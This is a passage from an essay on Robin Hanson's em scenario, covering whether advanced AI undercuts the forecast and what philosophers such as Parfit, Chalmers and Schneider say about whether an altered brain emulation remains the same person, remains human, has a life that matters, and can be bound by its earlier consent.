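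A takeover would not necessarily produce more heavily altered ems than a market would. In Shulman's version, a government scans loyal experts, tests every change for its effect on their motives and often returns them to saved states. With no rivals, it could reject a change that made its ems 10 per cent cheaper but a little strange. It could also impose any alterations it liked on everyone.

### Hanson's assumption about AI

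Hanson assumed that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities, so ems would be the best workers available for a substantial period. He based this partly on an informal survey. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, he asked about 15 AI experts how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfields had covered in the past 20 years. The subfields included natural language processing, analogical reasoning and robotic grasping. Most said less than 10 per cent, and only one saw progress speeding up, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). At 10 per cent every 20 years, the remaining 90 per cent would take 180 years.

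That forecast has failed. Human ems are still distant, while AI already does much of the work Hanson expected ems to do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes systems that often complete very large software projects when the results are easy to check, and that speed up AI research. Ruth's job is one of those they do best. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, describes the dread and excitement among mathematicians after AI solved many open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow.

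AI is also automating work that calls for judgment, though less completely. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35 staff of the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it. In *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, Scott Alexander, who doubted in 2016 that ems would come first, gave a 25 per cent chance of AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2034. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole 2026) reports a warning from the economist Anton Korinek, who leads research at Anthropic, that fully automating AI research could trigger a growth explosion within three years. Few people expect a human em by any of those dates.

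Hanson was still presenting the scenario in a talk in 2026. His fullest later defence, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, must be several years old, since it treats Windows 10 as the latest version, but it no longer depends on AI being less than halfway to human level. He argues that computers gain on people mainly because their hardware keeps improving and brains don't. Ems would run on the same hardware as other software, so they could win back many jobs that humans had lost. He also expects brains to stay ahead for a long time at the tasks they do best, because they are more tightly integrated. He thinks his book would remain a fair guide even if ems earned only 10 per cent of the world's income. He put the chance that it would be a useful guide at 80 per cent, compared with the 5 or 10 per cent he gave in the book (quotations of the passage differ).

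The same post calls it "crazy", though not impossible, to expect one research team to find a few insights that let it build a system better than all others at nearly everything. So far, as he expected, no single team has pulled far ahead of the rest. But he also expected general ability to emerge slowly from many specialised tools, and instead a few general-purpose models have learned to program, prove theorems and draft economic reports. That makes it harder to believe that a large class of mental work will be left for ems to do when they arrive. In a 2025 podcast, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, he still argued that large programs inevitably rot, and suggested that AI could make software developers richer by increasing demand for their work.

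Even if ems had come first, other AI might soon have overtaken them. In 2008, Shulman asked Hanson whether a million copies of a mathematician like John von Neumann, running at 1,000 times human speed, couldn't build a superhuman AI within a calendar month. Salamon likewise says that emulation is "not a stable resting point" in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. Hanson, however, expected the em economy to double many times before anyone wrote software as capable as a human.

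### If capable AI comes first

AI would probably make ems easier to build and to alter. It could trace cells through brain images, fit the cell models that researchers now lack, and search for combinations of tweaks more cleverly than a firm testing them blindly. Hanson's technicians can't redesign a brain because they don't understand it. An AI that had spent the equivalent of centuries studying one might understand it, and deep redesign would then be much more likely to work.

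But the commercial reason for altering ems might disappear. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if machines can replace people in every task while other essential resources stay scarce, each extra worker will add less than the last, and wages could fall below what a person needs to live. An em's subsistence level is the cost of her hardware. If AI can do Ruth's daily work for 20, and running her costs 100, no employer will pay her enough to live on. All 500 tweaks together would lower the cost of Ruth's work to about 71, still far more than the AI's 20.

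The result would be different if AI were only slightly cheaper than Ruth. At an AI price of 95, the unaltered Ruth loses her job, but the copy whose hardware costs 90 keeps hers. Ems could then keep paid work only by accepting every useful alteration. This might happen in the occupations where Hanson expects brains to keep an advantage, or for a period on the way to much cheaper AI, in which case the pressure to alter ems would be strongest just before they became unemployable.

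After that, most ems would exist for other reasons. People might have themselves scanned to avoid dying, families might pay to keep a parent running, and researchers might want a few to study. Savings or gifts would pay for the hardware, and an em content to live at human speed would need very little. Nobody could evict a Ruth in this position for being 10 per cent less efficient than an altered copy. She might still want a better memory or less anxiety, and with an AI's help she could probably have them, but she would be choosing them for herself and could take as long as she liked.

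## When an altered em stops being the same person, or stops being human

If Ruth could choose her own alterations, she would want to know whether she would still exist afterwards to enjoy them. Other people might ask whether the altered em was still human, or whether anyone needed to care what happened to it. These questions can have different answers, though calling an em a "copy of a person" makes them sound like one question.

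Suppose technicians overwrite Ruth's memories and character with those of her colleague Daniel. The result isn't Ruth, but it is an ordinary human mind, and hurting it would be wrong.

Suppose Ruth gradually improves herself over 200 subjective years, until she can hold an entire operating system in her head and follow ten conversations at once. She remembers her childhood and still writes to her sister, so she has a good claim to be Ruth. Her life matters as much as ever, but her mind is no longer much like a human one.

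A firm might also strip out Ruth's memories, language and reasoning until what remained was roughly the mind of a frightened dog. Hardly anyone would call that Ruth, or a human mind, but it could still suffer, so tormenting it would be wrong.

### Whether Ruth survives the scan

Philosophers disagree about whether even an unaltered em would be the person it came from. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 54 per cent of 1,016 philosophers thought that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would kill them, and 27 per cent thought the person would survive.

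Chalmers gives arguments both for and against an upload being the same person as the original. In the argument against, a scan leaves Dave's brain intact, so there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. We would naturally say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his friends and possessions. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn DigiDave into Dave.

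On the other side, suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. No single replacement seems enough to kill him, so after 100 months he should still be Dave. Doing it over hours or seconds doesn't seem different in principle, and the limiting case is to replace everything at once. Chalmers leans towards survival but would hesitate before an upload that destroyed his brain. He is reasonably confident that he would survive only a gradual upload, which isn't how Hanson's ems would be made.

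The philosopher Susan Schneider is more doubtful. In *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, she and Mandik discuss Jake Sullivan, a character in a Robert Sawyer novel who uploads his mind to escape a brain tumour. The scan copies his brain precisely, but he wakes up on the operating table, still in his original body. They point out that objects normally follow a continuous path through space, whereas Jake's brain never moved. An upload can also run in several places at once, and at most one of those copies could be Jake. They conclude that people who upload at best create copies of themselves.

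Pete Mandik suggests that a mind may be abstract, like a novel, which remains one story however many copies are printed. Schneider replies that minds have locations, change and cause things, whereas a program in this abstract sense, like an equation, does not. She thinks a mind is at most a particular physical system running a program. If she is right, moving Ruth to another machine might end one person and start another, which would be a bigger concern for Ruth than a small tweak.

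Schneider and Mandik also contrast a cautious person, who would refuse enhancement until someone had confirmed that consciousness survives it, with a person who has what Mandik calls "metaphysical daring" and would bet that it does. Mandik argues that daring minds may make more copies of themselves and so do better evolutionarily. Competition would therefore favour clans who believed that an altered copy was still themselves, whether or not they were right, so their confidence would be poor evidence for that belief.

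### A series of tweaks

Even if Ruth died when the firm scanned her, the em could still ask whether she, the em, would survive a tweak. In the best-known treatment of gradual change, *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a surgeon with a long row of switches, each of which replaces a few of Parfit's memories or traits with Napoleon's. It is hard to believe that any one switch could determine whether he survived. But if none could, he would survive all of them, and the resulting man, who thought and felt exactly like Napoleon, would still be Parfit.

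Some people accept this because of an argument that Parfit takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If the surgeon were going to hurt you while he flipped the switches, you would probably dread all of the pain, including what came after your memories had gone. Parfit responds with a "Combined Spectrum", in which the body changes as well. At the far end, scientists have destroyed his brain and body and made a replica of Greta Garbo out of new matter, and nobody would call that replica Parfit.

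The point is simpler to make with ems. Technicians could divide all the differences between Ruth's file and Daniel's into 1,000 batches and change Ruth's to match his one batch at a time. After the first batch, Ruth has forgotten a bus journey and likes coffee slightly less. After the last, her file is identical to Daniel's, and the firm could have got the same result by loading Daniel's file onto her machine.

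Parfit thinks it more plausible that the question "Is this still Ruth?" is empty in the middle of the series than that she ceases to exist at one exact point, say between batches 482 and 483. If the question is empty, someone who knew which of her memories, desires and traits remained would know everything there was to know. No experiment could find an exact point, even if there were one, because the batches also change who the em believes she is.

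*The Combined Spectrum* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, objects that if there is no fact about whether Ruth is the em at batch 500, there is also no fact about whether she sees the white room that this em sees, which seems impossible. Parfit could answer that the em certainly sees the room, and that the only open question is whether to call the em Ruth. That answer would probably satisfy a technician comparing the files more than it would satisfy Ruth the night before, when she is wondering whether she will see the room.

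Employers would change what Ruth wanted and leave most of her memories alone, rather than try to turn her into Daniel. Parfit counts memories, affections, intentions and character among the direct connections between a person and her past. He distinguishes connectedness, which is having many such connections, from continuity, which needs only an unbroken chain of overlapping ones.

Suppose each of 20 tweaks preserves 90 per cent of Ruth's remaining connections to her original self. Every version of her is strongly connected to the one before, but the last keeps only about 12 per cent (0.9^20) of the original connections. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives even a complete overhaul of her mind, if it happens one component at a time with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. Ruth would meet that condition. Parfit would add that Ruth cares about more than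 continuity, since she could lose her love for everyone she knows and still be continuous with her original self.

Gradualness seems an odd test of survival for an em in any case. A technician could pause Ruth and make all 20 tweaks at once, or let her run for a minute after each one. The final minds would be almost the same, so it is hard to believe that she would survive one procedure and not the other.

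Whether Ruth welcomes a change also matters more than how large it is. Parfit imagines hypnosis that rids him of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and all memory of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to his old self, but better off. Ruth might likewise prefer to lose her anxiety, but think that an equally large change that made her indifferent to her sister was nearly as bad as death.

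Hanson writes that it isn't clear whether em identity "degrades continuously or discretely" as copies grow more different. In a passage from his book that Caplan quotes on Econlib, he expects that ems who make a plan and then split up to carry it out will feel they are the same person. Copies who openly disagree are more likely to see themselves as different people, so clans may discourage open disagreement. A tweak that changed Ruth's opinions might therefore separate her from her clan sooner than a much larger tweak that improved her memory.

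This forecast is about how ems would feel, so it doesn't settle who they would be. Clans that shared debts and property would still need a rule for membership, perhaps that an em leaves the clan after her fiftieth tweak. Parfit accepts that people can draw such lines but thinks they can't have any moral significance, because the cases on either side are almost identical. On his view, the fiftieth tweak would change the em's debts and property but nothing else of importance.

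### Tests of being human

One way to decide whether an em is human is to ask whether its mind lies within the range of human variation. Schneider and Mandik quote a roughly similar test from Bostrom, who defines posthumans as beings whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present people that they are "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards".

Another test is whether the em keeps the major human capacities, such as language, reasoning and affection. Hanson relies on a similar distinction when he expects ems to lose inclinations rather than whole capacities. A third test requires only that the mind descend from a human one. The table applies all three tests to some altered ems.

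| Altered em | Within the human range? | Keeps the major capacities? | Descends from a human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels no sexual desire | Yes | Yes, unless sexual desire is one of them | Yes |
| Cannot lose focus | No, in this respect | Doubtful | Yes |
| Two ems merged into one | In character, yes; in memory, no | Yes | Yes, from two |

The em without sexual desire is the easiest case, because some living people have none either, sometimes because of an antidepressant. A test that excluded this em would exclude those people too.

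Nobody can work all day without a lapse of attention, so the em who can't lose focus is outside the human range in that respect. Whether she has lost a major capacity depends on what else the change removed. She is just an extraordinarily steady worker if she can still stop to ask whether the project is worth finishing, but if she can't, she has lost the ability to reconsider what she is doing, which seems much more important than daydreaming.

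It also matters whether the effect ever stops. People don't lose the capacity for speech when they fall asleep, and an em whose mind can wander every evening hasn't lost the capacity for mind-wandering. If her employer never switches the tweak off, she has that capacity only in theory.

Parfit imagines a case similar to merging ems, in which two people's bodies grow into one while they are unconscious. The person who wakes up remembers both lives and keeps whichever tastes and plans are compatible, while opposite ones cancel out. Parfit's example is "a tone-deaf floating voter" formed from one person who loves Wagner and votes Socialist and another who hates Wagner and votes Conservative.

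There are plenty of those already, though none who remembers two childhoods. Parfit thinks the new person is best described as neither of the originals, although they needn't regard the fusion as equivalent to death. A merger could therefore produce a mind that was plainly human but wasn't either of the people who went into it. (Two copies of Ruth who had been apart for a month would lose far less, because they would agree about nearly everything.)

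Descent would be the easiest test to check, since records could settle it, but it counts too many beings as human. Schneider and Mandik describe someone who starts buying brain enhancements in 2025 and by 2250 runs on silicon, differing from an ordinary AI only in having once been a natural human. The descent test counts this being as human, along with the remnant of Ruth that has the mind of a frightened dog. The capacities test is too strict when applied to individuals, because newborn babies can't speak or reason.

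The range test suits Hanson's forecasts best, but it doesn't determine how ems should be treated. Caplan conflates the two issues on Econlib (2016) when he says that Hanson tacitly assumes "ems are just as human as you or me". He argues that someone agnostic about this would have given about half the book to biological humans, rather than roughly 2 per cent. But a forecaster could write mainly about ems because they would do nearly all the work, without having decided whether their lives mattered.

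### Whether a life of nothing but work matters

If ems have no experiences, it is hard to see how anything could be good or bad for them. Chalmers uses the same gradual replacement of Dave's brain to argue that an accurate emulation would be conscious. If Dave's consciousness disappeared along the way, it would have to either vanish when some tiny component was replaced or fade while he kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers thinks it is more plausible that Dave would stay conscious throughout.

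That argument applies to exact duplicates of a working brain, which a tweaked em is not. But one could start instead with a living person who had taken a drug with the same effect as the tweak, and replace that person's brain piece by piece. For a deeply redesigned em, there might be no such person, so the argument is less reassuring.

In the Slate Star Codex review, Alexander raises a different doubt. He isn't sure what it would mean for fully tweaked ems to be conscious, because "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness". At best, he thinks, if employers used wireheading liberally, the ems' world would be a weak version of one in which everything had been converted into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure.

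Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that Alexander values leisure so much that he can't see people who focus on their work as human, conscious or of any moral value. Hanson points out that the people we respect and celebrate tend to be workaholics, so he doesn't believe most of us would find no value in ems like them.

This reply works well for the ems Hanson expects, who work 12 hours a day and then go home to someone. It works less well for the ems Alexander describes, who can't think about anything but work. People admire a surgeon who works 80 hours a week partly because she cares about her patients and could have spent the time on something else, but these ems have only the long hours in common with her.

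Alexander's phrase goes too far in the other direction. A bad toothache matters even though the person suffering from it isn't doing anything interesting with consciousness. Alexander's complaint makes more sense as a claim that these lives would contain very little of value than as a reason to think they wouldn't matter.

How much an altered em like Ruth is missing depends on what makes a life go well. The *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* also report what 967 philosophers think about that. Ten per cent chose pleasure or experience, 19 per cent the satisfaction of desires, and 53 per cent an "objective list", meaning goods such as friendship or knowledge that benefit people whether or not they want them. If Ruth delights in fixing bugs and wants nothing else, she has an excellent life by either of the first two standards. By most objective lists, she is missing a great deal, even if she never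 notices.

Hanson asks readers who dislike the em world to look at it first as its typical residents do, and to listen to what they enjoy and take pride in. Alexander answers that people may defend their own values even if those values are provincial and arbitrary. Hanson's approach also works less well for altered ems. If employers have merely selected people who love their work, those people's enthusiasm is some evidence that they are living well, but if an employer has set Ruth's enthusiasm directly, her answer about how she likes her life mostly reflects that setting.

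### Whether consent carries over

Ruth's agreement before the change might seem better evidence, since she gave it with her own mind. Suppose she agrees on Monday to a tweak that will make her care much less about everything except her code, and signs a clause telling the firm to ignore any later objections. On Tuesday the altered Ruth asks the firm to undo the tweak.

If she is the same person, her latest decision should count. Parfit gives the analogy of a general who orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to disregard any later order, and then orders a retreat. The troops should follow the later order and retreat. If she is a different person, Monday's Ruth had no authority over her, because people can commit only themselves. Monday's consent may have justified making the change, but it doesn't justify refusing to reverse it in either case.

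Clouded judgement is an exception. If you ask a friend never to give you cigarettes, the friend can refuse even when you beg, because addiction is affecting your judgement. A firm could say the same of Ruth on Tuesday, but it would have to admit that its own tweak had impaired her judgement, which is a poor reason to leave the tweak in place.

A successful tweak would more likely leave her with no wish to object. Suppose the firm had promised to restore her on Friday, and on Friday she refuses. Parfit describes a similar case, in which a young Russian socialist will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as somebody else. In middle age he asks. Parfit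 thinks she could reasonably believe that he can't release her from the promise, since she made it to the young man she married.

The firm might owe it to Monday's Ruth to restore her in the same way. But if it overwrites Friday's Ruth, it ends a mind that wants to continue. The Russian's wife had to choose between the young man's wishes and the older man's, whereas the firm could start Monday's Ruth from a saved copy on a second machine and leave the altered one running, if somebody paid for the extra hardware.

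Parfit also distinguishes between making a promise and receiving one. A person can promise to help someone "and all of your later selves", and no change in the recipient undermines that promise. It is less clear that people can bind their own later selves, and he finds it plausible that a commitment weakens as the person who made it becomes less connected to their earlier self. If the firm promised to care for Ruth and all her later selves after a bad tweak, it would have to keep that promise however much she changed. But if she had promised the firm five years' work in return, each tweak it made to her would weaken her obligation to complete the work.
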